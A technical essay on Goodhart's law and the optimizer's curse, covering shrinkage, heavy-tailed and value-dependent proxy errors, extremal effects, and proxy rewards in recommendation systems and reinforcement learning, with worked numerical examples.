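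*The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) considers a chain of separate choices and explains that a naive estimate of their results is too optimistic, even when the decisions themselves are not bad. Suppose a hospital chooses between two treatments for each of a hundred patient groups, always picking the one with the higher estimated benefit, and the two treatments are equally good in every group. If each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of one, the hospital will overestimate the average benefit by about 0.56. The random error in that average is only about 0.08, because averaging over many decisions reduces random error, but it does not reduce the overestimate.

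Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. If several firms estimate the cost of a job and the lowest bid wins the contract, the winner has probably underestimated the cost. Here the error itself can cause a loss, because the firm has committed to a price based on its estimate.

Scientists run into the winner's curse when they report only statistically significant results, which usually means estimates at least 1.96 standard errors from zero (the standard error is the typical size of the estimate's error). Van Zwet and Gelman (2020) point out in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* that the resulting exaggeration is large when the true effect is small compared with the noise. If the true effect is one standard error, the significant estimates average about 2.5 times that size. If it is three standard errors, they are only about 9% too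 large on average. People may notice the same thing in everyday life, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the examples of supermarket queues that turn out slower than expected and second dates that are less exciting than first ones.

### Shrinking the estimates

Since the overestimate is predictable on average, a selector can correct for it. Smith and Winkler's solution, which *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes at length, is Bayesian. The selector starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing any estimates, and states how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule then combines the two, and the selector chooses the option with the highest revised value. If the true values in the normal model have an average of μ, the revised estimate is

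μ + r²(U − μ)

This pulls every estimate towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. In the earlier example, with μ = 0 and r² = 0.64, a score of 3 gives an estimated true value of 1.92.

If the prior is right, the true value of the option with the highest revised estimate will, on average, match that estimate. One reader objected in a comment that revising only produces a new batch of estimates, so the same problem should come back when someone picks the highest. It doesn't, because the two batches are unbiased in different senses. The original estimates average out to the truth if we fix the true value and repeat the measurement many times. With the revised estimates, the true values of all the options that received a given estimate average out to that estimate. The second sense matters here because a selector knows the estimates and not the true values.

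When every estimate is equally noisy, shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged. When the noise is unequal, shrinkage can change the choice, as another comment on the same post shows with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is labeled 50, and that label is exact. Each of the other nine labels is the real number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. Those labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine of these boxes hold 45 coins, so the box labeled 60 looks best but holds fewer coins than the first box.

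Someone who knew only the labels and the size of the dice could have avoided the mistake. The nine noisy labels have an average of 48.6 and a variance of about 72. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, even if all nine boxes held the same amount. The difference of about 5 is an estimate of the variance in the real contents, so only about 7% of a label's distance from the average is likely to be real. The revised estimate for the box marked 60 is therefore about 49.4, slightly less than the guaranteed 50 coins.

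In this example the data supplied the prior, but three or four options are too few for that. Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian method requires somebody to come up with the probability distributions, and the correction is only as good as they are. Suppose that V has a standard deviation of 1 and X of 0.75, but the selector believes that V has a standard deviation of 2. The selector will shrink scores by 12% instead of 36%. The true values of the top 1% will still fall short of their revised estimates by 0.79 on average, compared with 1.20 without correction.

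van Zwet and Gelman would estimate the prior from a large collection of similar studies. A theorem by Charles Stein makes the choice of prior less worrying than it seems. When someone estimates three or more unrelated quantities with equal, independent normal errors, some amount of shrinkage reduces the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. But the theorem is about the total, and it doesn't guarantee that the estimate for the winning option will be right on average.

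Ben-Haim proposes doing without a prior. The selector sets a minimum acceptable result q and prefers the option with the largest (U − q)/s, where U is the option's estimate and s is the scale of its error. This ratio measures how far the estimate can be too high, in multiples of s, before the result falls below the minimum. Suppose one option has an estimate of 60 with an error scale of 10, and another has 52 with an error scale of 2. If the minimum is 45, the second option is safer, with a ratio of 3.5 against 1.5. If the minimum is 55, only the first option's estimate meets it. This method is reasonable for someone who must meet a requirement, but it does not forecast the result.

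A second measurement is often the simplest solution. Garrabrant suggests using one proxy to choose and another, with an independent error, to estimate the value of the choice. Because the second error did not affect the choice, the second estimate is unbiased even for the chosen option. Machine-learning researchers do the same when they set aside data for testing.

### Mild or unavoidable

Garrabrant ranks the regressional effect as the mildest because the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice. Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect the most fundamental and write that "it cannot be avoided". These judgements are compatible if we separate how much the proxy overestimates the chosen option's true value from how far that true value falls below the best candidate's.

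Shrinkage or a second measurement can remove the overestimate. The loss from picking the wrong candidate is (1 − r)z, and shrinkage does not reduce it in the normal model, because rescaling every score in the same way leaves r unchanged. Only a better proxy reduces this loss. For example, if r is 0.8, averaging the proxy with a second one whose error is equally large but independent raises r to about 0.88. For the best of a hundred candidates, this increase in r reduces the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.29 standard deviations.

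Garrabrant's advice to choose the highest proxy value is right when the errors are equally large and the selector must choose something. It can fail when some estimates are much noisier than others, as with the boxes of coins, or when the selector could choose nothing. Suppose V is the benefit of a project, r is again 0.8, and every project costs 2.5 in the same units. The top 1% by proxy all score above 2.9 and so look worth funding, but their true value averages 2.13. A funder who trusted the scores would pick the best projects available and lose an average of 0.37 on each.

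## Heavy-tailed and uneven errors: when harder selection stops paying

With normal errors, a stricter cut-off always raises the average true value of the selected items. This depends on errors becoming rare very quickly as their size increases. If they become rare more slowly, the average can stop rising, or rise and then fall, even when the proxy correlates well with the true value before selection.

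### Where a high score comes from

If two strangers have a combined height of 13 feet, both are probably very tall, because a pair of very tall people is more common than an extremely tall person paired with someone of ordinary height. If they have a combined wealth of $20 million, one of them probably has nearly all of it. Wealth has a heavy tail, so a very rich person paired with an ordinary one is more common than two people with $10 million each.

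A proxy score is also a sum, U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and both have densities proportional to e^(−|x|^c), where a smaller c gives a heavier tail. If the score is t, the likelihood that the true value is v is proportional to

e^(−|v|^c − |t−v|^c)

With c = 2, both curves are normal. For a score of 10, the exponent is −50 if V and X contribute 5 each and −100 if one of them contributes everything, so the even split is e^50 times as likely. With c = 1/2 and a score of 100, the exponent is about −14.1 for an even split and −10 if one variable contributes everything, so the lopsided split is about 63 times as likely. The change comes at c = 1, where every split with V between 0 and the total score t is equally likely.

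Even with c = 1/2, harder selection keeps raising the average true value as long as V and X have the same distribution, because half of the very high scores come from a high V. But if V has only half the spread of X, a score of 100 is 63 times less likely to come entirely from V than entirely from X, and a score of 1,000 is about 490,000 times less likely. Almost every very high score then comes from error, and the cases with those scores have ordinary true values.

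### How much an extra unit of true value helps

A case with true value v passes a threshold t if its error exceeds t − v, so one more unit of true value lowers the error it needs by one. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 3 is 43 times as common as one above 4, and an error above 6 is about 770 times as common as one above 7. Each extra unit of true value therefore multiplies the chance of passing by a larger factor as the threshold rises.

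If each doubling of the error instead makes it four times rarer, an error above 9 is only 23% more common than one above 10, and an error above 99 is only 2% more common than one above 100. An extra unit of V therefore hardly helps at very strict thresholds.

Kwa and colleagues turn this contrast into two theorems about selection by threshold, which accompany their results on training with a penalty. Both assume that V and X are independent. The theorem for light tails says that if V has a finite average but no upper limit, and

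P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows,

then E[V | U > t] grows without limit. To see why, pick any level k and compare the cases with V below k to the cases with V above k + 1. The lower group needs an error of more than t − k, and the upper group can pass with one unit less. As t rises, the lower group's chance of passing becomes negligible next to the upper group's, so eventually the average V among the cases that pass exceeds k. This holds for every k. The theorem sets no condition on how often V is large, so it covers a V that rarely goes far above its average.

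The theorem for heavy tails has three conditions:

- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, which means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high level about twice as often as one error does: P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 for some p greater than 1.

Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V], so in the limit the selected cases are on average no better than cases picked at random.

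Under the subexponential condition, a large sum usually comes from one large term. Two errors add up to a huge total about as often as at least one of them is huge, which is about twice as often as a given error is huge.

The proof, first published in the technical post *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, divides the values of V into four ranges using a boundary h that grows very slowly with the threshold t. Nearly all cases have V between −h and h, where the chance of passing hardly depends on V, so selection barely changes the distribution of V there. Cases with V below −h are already rare, and selection makes them rarer. Cases with V between h and t − h pass only if X is also fairly large, and this combination is very unlikely when X is subexponential. In the remaining cases, V is above t − h and reaches the threshold almost by itself, but these are much rarer than cases where X does.

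The factor t^p accounts for the few cases with enormous V, which can raise the average a lot. Suppose P(X > t) falls as t^−3 and P(V > t) as t^−3.5, so V has the lighter tail. At a threshold of 10,000, V is responsible for only about 1% of the scores that pass, but it exceeds 10,000 in those cases. The average V among the selected cases is therefore above 100, and it keeps growing with the threshold. Someone who funds thousands of the selected cases may do very well, even though any single pick will probably be ordinary. If P(V > t) falls as t^−4.5 instead, the contribution of these rare cases to the average shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises.

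### Errors on the borderline

An exponential tail, where each extra unit of error is rarer by the same factor, satisfies neither theorem. An extra unit of V then multiplies the chance of passing by the same factor at every high threshold, so the average V among those selected levels off as the threshold rises. Suppose V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and X has a Laplace (two-sided exponential) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.75. The proxy again correlates with V at 0.8, but the average V never exceeds 1.89, however strict the selection. With normal errors of the same size, the average V is already 2.69 among the top 0.1%.

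El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through a similar case in which V is uniform, meaning equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the error is exponential. If the error averages 0.1, the correlation between U and V is 0.94. Among the top 10% of cases by U, the average V is 0.90, and stricter selection does not raise it. The correlation among the selected cases is exactly zero at that cutoff or any stricter one, because the exponential distribution is memoryless. Once an error exceeds the amount a case needed to reach the cutoff, the expected excess is the same whatever that amount was, so a higher score gives no more information about V.

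### Skilled firms and lucky firms

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens had earlier proved a version of the heavy-tail result for a case with only two levels of true value (*When More Selection is Worse*, 2017). In their model, half of all firms are skilled (V = 1), half are unskilled (V = 0), and a firm's performance is its skill plus luck. As the performance threshold rises, the share of skilled firms above it returns to 50% if and only if luck has a long tail. Luck X has a long tail if P(X > x + y) / P(X > x) → 1 as x → ∞ for every positive y, so luck that exceeds a very high x will almost certainly exceed x + y too. Every subexponential distribution has this property.

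The following table gives the share of skilled firms among those above a threshold for three distributions of luck. The normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1, the Laplace tail shrinks by a factor of e for each unit, and the Cauchy distribution (Student-t with one degree of freedom) has a very heavy tail.

| Performance above | Normal luck | Laplace luck | Cauchy luck |
|---|---|---|---|
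| 0 | 63% | 62% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 73% | 67% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 63% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 53% |

With Cauchy luck, an observer who wants to copy skilled firms should study those that did fairly well, not the best performers.

Denrell and colleagues also simulated an industry of 50 firms in which new firms replaced the worst-performing 10% in each round. Each firm kept the luck it started with. When luck was normally distributed, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When luck followed a Cauchy distribution, the share rose and then fell back towards 50%, and firms that had survived 100 rounds were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

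The decline disappeared when firms drew new luck in every round, even with the Cauchy distribution. Surviving many rounds then means passing many separate tests, and the early, easier tests still provide evidence of skill. If firms with Cauchy luck have to exceed a performance of 1 in each of five independent rounds, about 1.6% succeed, and 97% of those are skilled. If they instead face a single test that only 1.6% pass, just 51% of those who pass are skilled. When errors have heavy tails, several moderate tests with independent errors can therefore identify skilled firms far better than one severe test.

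### When the true value has a ceiling

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also consider a uniform V with an error that follows a power law. The density of the error falls as x^−β above some minimum, and β has to exceed 3 for the error to have a finite variance. They prove that as selection gets harder, the average V of the selected group first rises, then falls back to the average without selection. The next table shows this for β = 4, where the chance that the error exceeds a given size falls eightfold each time that size doubles. I've scaled the error so that U and V correlate at 0.9.

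| Cases kept | Average V |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 49% | 0.74 |
| Top 11.5% | 0.89 |
| Top 0.75% | 0.75 |
| Top 0.16% | 0.67 |
| Top 0.005% | 0.56 |

Keeping the top 0.75% is about as good as keeping the top half. Beyond the peak, the average V at a threshold of m is m/(2m − 1), which approaches one half as m grows.

During the decline, U and V are negatively correlated among the selected cases. Power-law errors with β = 4 that exceed a given level average 1.5 times that level. At a threshold of 10, a case with V = 0 needs an error above 10 to pass. Such errors average 15, so the case's score averages 15 when it passes. A case with V = 1 needs an error above 9. Such errors average 13.5, so its score averages 14.5. The case with V = 0 is less likely to pass, but scores higher on average when it does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that this correlation can be as low as −0.5 for a very small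 error. It returns to zero as selection becomes still stricter.

They draw a rule of thumb from this model: it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of cases than

α = √(1/r² − 1)

With r = 0.9 this is about 48% (reported as 49%), so a selector should take at least the top half. With r = 0.99 it is 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule assumes that V has a ceiling and that the error is independent of V and follows a power law, so it doesn't apply to a proxy with normal errors, whatever its correlation. Even when these assumptions hold, the rule is too strict. In the table, the best place to stop is the top 11.5%, about a quarter of the smallest fraction the rule allows. This is partly because El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat V as having a standard deviation of 1, while a uniform variable between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29.

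For a uniform V with log-normal errors, whose logarithm is normal, their numerical results suggest that as selection gets harder, the average V rises, falls, and then rises again, higher than before, though they warn that the calculation may be unreliable. If the second rise is real, it must end, because log-normal errors are subexponential and the theorem of Kwa and colleagues implies that the average V eventually returns to one half.

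### When the true value has the heavier tail

Heavy-tailed errors do little harm if the true value has an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang model V as a power law with exponent γ and the error as a power law with exponent β. If γ is smaller than β, the correlation between U and V among the selected cases approaches 1 as selection becomes stricter. The highest scores then come almost entirely from V, and the proxy is more accurate at the extremes than in the middle. A donor who believes that the best charities are thousands of times better than typical ones, and that estimates are rarely wrong by that much, can reasonably trust very high estimates.

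El-Mhamdi and Hoang write that the proxy becomes negatively correlated with V if the error has the heavier tail, but their formula gives this result only if γ exceeds β by more than one. With a smaller difference, the correlation stays positive and the average V keeps rising, as in the example with tails of t^−3 and t^−3.5.

The decline can also come very late. With β = 3.5, γ = 7 and a small error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that it began only when the selector kept about one case in four million.

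### How soon the decline comes

Theorems about limits don't establish whether an ordinary selector will ever reach the decline. Kwa and colleagues simulated this by picking the highest U among up to 65,536 candidates. Except when the errors came from a Lévy distribution, V had a standard deviation of 2 and X had one of 1, so the proxy correlated with V at about 0.89. With normal errors, V rose throughout. Six other combinations used errors that were log-normal or from a Student-t distribution with three or five degrees of freedom. In five of these, V started to decline at around 100 or 1,000 candidates, and in the sixth it peaked much later. With Lévy errors, whose tail is so heavy that their mean is infinite, V never rose significantly above its unselected average.

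*Whether or Where?* (2026) reports similar simulations with a uniform V and Student-t errors. With between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, V eventually fell as the number of candidates grew at all six correlation levels in the study, though higher correlations made the decline later and milder. With 10 degrees of freedom, the results were borderline, and with 30, V was still rising at the largest number of candidates. Laplace errors never produced a decline.

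All Student-t distributions have heavy tails, so the theorem predicts an eventual decline even with 30 degrees of freedom, though it may come too late to matter in practice. A bounded error can't have a heavy tail, but it can still cause a decline if it behaves like a heavy-tailed error over the range that selection reaches. The error's behavior in that range therefore matters much more to a selector than its behavior in the limit.

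### Names for the outcomes

We can sort these results by what happens to the average V as selection becomes stricter.

| Outcome | Average V | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises as far as possible, and U stays correlated with V | V has the heavier power-law tail |
| Benign | Rises as far as possible, but the correlation vanishes | V and X are both normal |
| Weak | Levels off below its maximum | Uniform V, exponential error |
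| Catastrophic | Returns to its unselected average | Uniform V, power-law error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | An error that is large only when V is low |

Majka and El-Mhamdi define every category here except "catastrophic", which comes from Kwa and colleagues. Majka and El-Mhamdi call a case "weak" whenever the average V stays below some level that is less than V's maximum, so their weak cases include the catastrophic ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "weak" for a correlation near zero between U and V among the selected cases, and "strong" for a negative correlation. A uniform V with a power-law error is therefore strong for El-Mhamdi and Hoang, weak for Majka and El-Mhamdi, and catastrophic for Kwa and colleagues. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also have an "infinite" category, in which the average V falls without limit.

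When V and the error X are independent, selection by threshold can't push the average V below its unselected level. A case with a higher V can pass with a smaller error, so its chance of passing is at least as good. The average V can therefore fall to its minimum, or without limit, only if the error depends on V.

### When the error depends on the true value

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems not to hold in practice, and they looked for a weaker assumption that would still guarantee success with light-tailed errors. They found that it isn't enough for the error to have a light tail and average zero at every level of V. In their counterexample, V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise.

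Among cases scoring above 10, the average V is about 0.6 with this proxy, compared with about 2.1 if every case had the same noisy normal error, even though this proxy measures all the unusually good and bad cases exactly. A case with an exact score can reach 10 only if V is 10, which is extremely rare, while a mediocre case needs only a positive five-sigma error. Nearly all very high scores therefore come from mediocre cases.

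Kwa and colleagues write that the average V in this example goes to 0 in the limit, but it goes to 1. Among the mediocre cases, those with V close to 1 need slightly less luck to reach the threshold, and this advantage grows as the threshold rises. So measuring good cases exactly limits the gain from selection but doesn't remove it. The example still shows that making the error smaller for the best cases can make selection worse, because with independent errors V would rise without limit.

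Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which V falls to its minimum. V follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so its lowest possible value is 0, and the error tends to be large only when V is small. Given V, the probability that the error exceeds x is

e^(−V((x/η)^(b−1) − 1))

for x above η, the smallest possible error. Over all cases together, the error follows a power law with exponent b. If the threshold is m, the average V among the selected cases eventually shrinks as (η/m)^(b−1). With η = 1 and b = 3, it is only about 0.0025 at a threshold of 20.

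In this example, a larger b (a lighter tail) makes V fall faster. Large errors become rarer, so a case needs an even smaller V to have a realistic chance of one. This result depends on the particular link between V and the error, so it doesn't show that lighter tails are generally worse. But when the error depends on V, the error's tail alone doesn't determine how V responds to harder selection.

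El-Mhamdi and Hoang's infinite case is harder to detect. The error has the same mean and variance at every level of V, but its tail is heavier where V is lower. An analyst who checked whether the proxy was biased or noisier at low V would find nothing wrong, and the proxy could correlate very highly with V. Yet as the threshold rises, the selected cases come from lower and lower levels of V, and their average V falls without limit.

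El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually come to like whatever they have seen. The proxy estimated user satisfaction but understated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy correlated with true satisfaction at 0.8. The best version had a true satisfaction score of 56,539, but the version with the highest proxy score had a true score of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a feedback loop can produce such an error without anyone designing it.

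### When some scores are less reliable than others

An error can depend on V simply because some kinds of cases are harder to measure. Suppose half of all cases have a true value of 1 and normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the other half have a true value of 0 and normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Cases with a true value of 1 make up 63% of those scoring above 0 and exactly half of those scoring above 2. They make up only 25% above 3 and about 0.5% above 5, so strict selection does much worse than picking at random, which would give 50%.

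*Variance matters more than mean in the extremes* explains that in an equal mixture of two normal groups, most cases above a high enough level come from the more variable group, however much lower its average is. For example, if one group has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the other has an average of −2 and a variance of 10, the second group supplies about 35% of the cases above 0 and 98% of the cases above 3.

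So true value can peak just below the top scores. *Too Good To Be True?* (Espinosa and Ray, 2022) studies an employer who must decide whether to keep a worker after seeing one noisy result. If good and bad workers' results are equally noisy, the employer should keep anyone above a threshold. If bad workers' results are noisier, the employer should keep only those in a middle range. In the example above, if a worker is equally likely to be good or bad at the start, that range runs from −0.18 to 2.85. A worker who scores 5 is about 65 times as likely to be bad as good.

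Espinosa and Ray argue that we should expect this pattern when workers can choose how much risk to take, because a bad worker has more to gain from a gamble. They mention fund managers who take large risks to hide a lack of skill. But the statistical effect doesn't depend on motives. Small schools and new charities may have less reliable scores just because there is less data about them.

Unequal reliability can also produce a heavy-tailed error. For example, a Student-t error is a normal error whose standard deviation varies randomly from case to case. If this variation is unrelated to V, very strict selection picks the noisiest cases, and their average V is close to the overall average. If the worse cases are noisier, the average V of those selected can fall below that. In simulations with unequal errors, *Whether or Where?* found that picking the highest score could be worse than choosing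 at random, including with a proxy whose rank accuracy was 0.828.

The remedy is to shrink each score according to its reliability, as with the boxes of gold coins. In the example with two groups, a selector who knew which group each case belonged to would choose the better group. The hump is a problem only for a selector who can't or doesn't distinguish reliable scores from unreliable ones.

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published a model of this kind in 2012. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes it as a model in which people differ in skill and in how strongly early success leads to more success. Because skill varies less than the strength of this reinforcement, the very top performers tend to be people of moderate skill whose early luck led to further success. The people with the highest expected skill rank a little below them.

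Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 acts in the American pop charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a top-20 hit reached only about 40th to 45th place on average with their next single. Acts that had reached positions 22 to 30 did best with their next single. This fits the model well, because the next single involves at least some new luck. It is less clear that the acts in positions 22 to 30 were more talented than the top-20 acts, since a novelty hit can sell well for reasons other than talent or luck.

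A Swedish study found a weaker version of the pattern for earnings. The blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes how researchers matched men's scores on a test for military service to their later wages. Average scores rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor a year (roughly €60,000), then levelled off, with a slight dip at the very top. Very high earnings have a heavy tail, so luck could explain the plateau. But it would also appear if cognitive ability stopped mattering for pay beyond some point, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart from the data.

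### Is "no better than random" a catastrophe?

Some readers have objected to the name "catastrophic Goodhart" because, in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, selection ends up no better than not selecting at all. One reader of the early posts worried that an AI company might take the result as good news, since it seems to prove that the worst case does no harm.

The researchers replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for a model completely losing its ability to do an old task when it learns a new one. Such a model doesn't become worse than random at the old task. They also pointed out that they had assumed the error was independent of V, which rules out anything worse than the starting point. They wanted to show that selection can fail even in this favourable case, and thought the more harmful cases, in which the error depends on V, were probably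 more important.

They added that the starting point may be bad. Developers train a language model on human feedback because they don't want to release it in its original state, so a method that brings no improvement has failed. And if a system has great power to affect the world, choosing randomly among its possible actions could be disastrous.

The reply justifies the theorem better than it justifies the name "catastrophe". *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an outcome in which a capable agent pursuing a proxy does worse than it would by following a policy that ignores the proxy. Outside machine learning, most people would expect a catastrophe to be worse than doing nothing, and other researchers use the word that way.

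When errors are heavy-tailed, the scores of the selected cases rise without limit as selection gets harder, while their true values return to the average. The gap between score and true value therefore also grows without limit, which can mean large losses for someone who has acted on the score. A donor who gives a fixed sum to the charity with the highest estimate would do no worse than by choosing at random, but one who gives in proportion to the estimate could lose almost everything on a single wild error.

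## When the relationship itself changes beyond the observed range

A proxy can fail even when its scores contain almost no noise, because the link between U and V may be different at very high scores than at ordinary ones. Garrabrant's example of this extremal effect is sugar. Our ancestors rarely found much of it, and those who sought it out were better nourished. People can now eat far more than anyone did then, and at those amounts more sugar means worse health. Shrinking the scores corrects for ordinary noise but does little against the extremal effect.

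### Normal variables inside a circle

Garrabrant's mathematical version starts with two correlated normal variables, U and V, and removes every case outside a large circle around the average. The correlation describes the cases that usually occur, while the circle limits which cases are possible.

Take a correlation of 0.9 and a radius of 5 standard deviations. The trend line puts the average V at 0.9U, and it leaves the circle where U² + (0.9U)² = 25, which gives

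U = 5/√1.81 ≈ 3.7

Beyond this point the trend line predicts values of V that can't occur. The highest possible V is √(25 − U²), which falls to 0 at U = 5.

| Proxy U | V on the trend line | Highest possible V | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.70 | 4.00 | 2.70 |
| 3.6 | 3.24 | 3.47 | 3.02 |
| 4.0 | 3.60 | 3.00 | 2.80 |
| 4.5 | 4.05 | 2.18 | 2.09 |
| 4.9 | 4.41 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 5.0 | 4.50 | 0 | 0 |

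Average V peaks near U = 3.6, slightly before the trend line leaves the circle, because the circle already excludes the cases with unusually high V at that point.

An ordinary sample would not show any of this. The circle removes only about one case in 3,400, so the correlation among the rest is still almost exactly 0.9. A researcher with a thousand cases would have about a 6% chance of seeing even one beyond the peak.

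The decline is also slow for a selector who can only draw candidates at random. The best of a million has a U of about 4.0 and an average V of 2.8. Reaching U = 4.5 takes a few hundred billion candidates, and reaching 4.9 takes more than 10²². But someone who can construct a case, for instance by adjusting a design step by step to raise its score, may reach U = 5 quickly. The extremal effect is therefore a bigger worry for methods that construct extreme cases than for methods that select from random draws.

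At U = 5, V is back at its unselected average, but only because the circle and the normal distribution have the same centre. If the circle's centre were at V = −2, V at the highest possible U would be two standard deviations below average.

### A model that is too simple, or a new regime

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways in which the observed relationship can fail further out. They call one of them model insufficiency. A single relationship holds everywhere, but the selector has learned only a simplified version of it. In the notation used here, their formula is

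U(s) = V(s) + X(s)

where s is the case and the error X(s) is a fixed function of the case instead of random noise. In the ordinary region this error is small. Selection on U moves towards cases where it is large. For example, an analyst may fit a straight line because the higher-order terms hardly matter in the data, and then use the line to choose cases for which they matter a lot.

Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* includes, in a list of such mistakes, a formula from biology that is nearly right over a narrow range. Biologists once expected an animal's resting energy use to grow as the 2/3 power of its mass, because bodies lose heat through their surface. Max Kleiber's observations in the 1930s pointed to the 3/4 power. If one animal is twice as heavy as another, the two formulas differ by only 6%. If it is a thousand times as heavy, the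 2/3 power predicts 100 times the energy use and the 3/4 power predicts 178 times.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the other case a change in regime. Here the selector may have learned the correct relationship for the observed region, but a different one holds beyond some level a:

V = U + c₁ where U ≤ a

V = U + c₂ where U > a

The relationship may change because of how the proxy is measured. An instrument's readings may be systematically too low above the wind speeds it was designed for, so storms with readings near the top of the scale do more damage than the pattern at lower readings would suggest. The process itself may also change. For example, wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, the part of the air that the ground directly affects.

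Robert Wadlow's height is an example of a new regime because it came from a pituitary disorder. Healthy tall men grow by a different process, so data on them are of little use in predicting a case like his. The simpler kind of failure probably contributed too. If a man 5'9" tall grew to Wadlow's 8'11" with the same proportions, he would weigh 3.7 times as much, but the cross-section of his leg bones would be only 2.4 times as large. The same scaling applies to men of ordinary height, but it makes little difference among them.

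With enough ordinary data, a selector can in principle detect a smooth curve in advance, but no amount of such data reveals a regime that none of the cases belong to. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar limit in machine learning, where a finite set of training examples specifies the learning objective on only part of the input space. Functions that fit the examples equally well can differ greatly on the rest.

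### When the proxy leaves something out

Garrabrant assumes a boundary, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how one can arise when the things people value compete for limited resources and the proxy covers only some of them.

Their example is a system that recommends content on a website. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designer gives the system a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement quality.

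The table below shows one path along this limit. The path starts with high diversity and well-being, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose for a site that ranks content by date or at random.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
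| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At the start, moving a little of the limited resource from diversity to revenue gains seven times as much value as it loses. When all four quantities equal 5, the gain and the loss are equal. After that, further shifts reduce true value, but the proxy still rises. The last 1% of improvement in the proxy lowers true value by 1.86 units, which leaves the site worse off than when it started.

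This example has no noise, and both parts of the proxy are good in themselves. The error X is minus the sum of diversity and well-being, which the proxy omits. While some resources are unused, a system can raise the proxy without reducing these qualities. Once all resources are in use, it can raise the proxy only by reducing them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles, every quality the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the system could reduce it a little more and use the freed resources to raise the proxy slightly. The result may still be acceptable if those lowest levels are not very bad.

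The other theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any fixed proxy that omits at least one quality will eventually push the true value below any given level, however low. The first is that moving far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state, which diminishing returns are typically enough to ensure. The second is that at least one omitted quality can fall far enough. In the table, the omitted qualities cannot fall below zero, so the damage is limited.

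How worrying this theorem is depends mostly on that last condition. A website that loses all its diversity is poor, but its owner can change it again. A quality such as human health or a habitable climate can fall to a much worse minimum. The theorem also assumes that nobody intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the decline disappears if the system leaves every omitted quality unchanged, though they acknowledge that this is hard to arrange when there are many such qualities and most are unknown.

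### Boundaries in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions that earn as much numerical reward as possible. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why training on an imperfect reward often helps at first and then does harm.

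A policy can be represented by a list of numbers, one for each combination of situation and action. Each number is how often the policy takes that action in that situation, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of the list. The proxy reward and the true reward are two sets of weights, and expected reward under each set increases fastest in a particular direction. The lists that policies can produce fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies without randomness.

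Suppose training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, it can't continue straight, so it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. Whether the true reward keeps rising then depends on the face.

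In two dimensions we can work this out exactly. Let α be the angle between the proxy's direction and the line perpendicular to the face, and suppose the true reward's direction is on the same side as that line. With both sets of weights scaled to length 1, each unit of movement along the face adds sin α to the proxy and changes the true reward by

sin(α − θ)

With θ = 40 degrees, each unit of movement inside the solid raises the true reward by 0.77. If the path then meets a face with α = 60 degrees, the true reward keeps rising, by 0.34 per unit. If the face has α = 30 degrees, the true reward falls by 0.17 per unit while the proxy still rises by 0.5.

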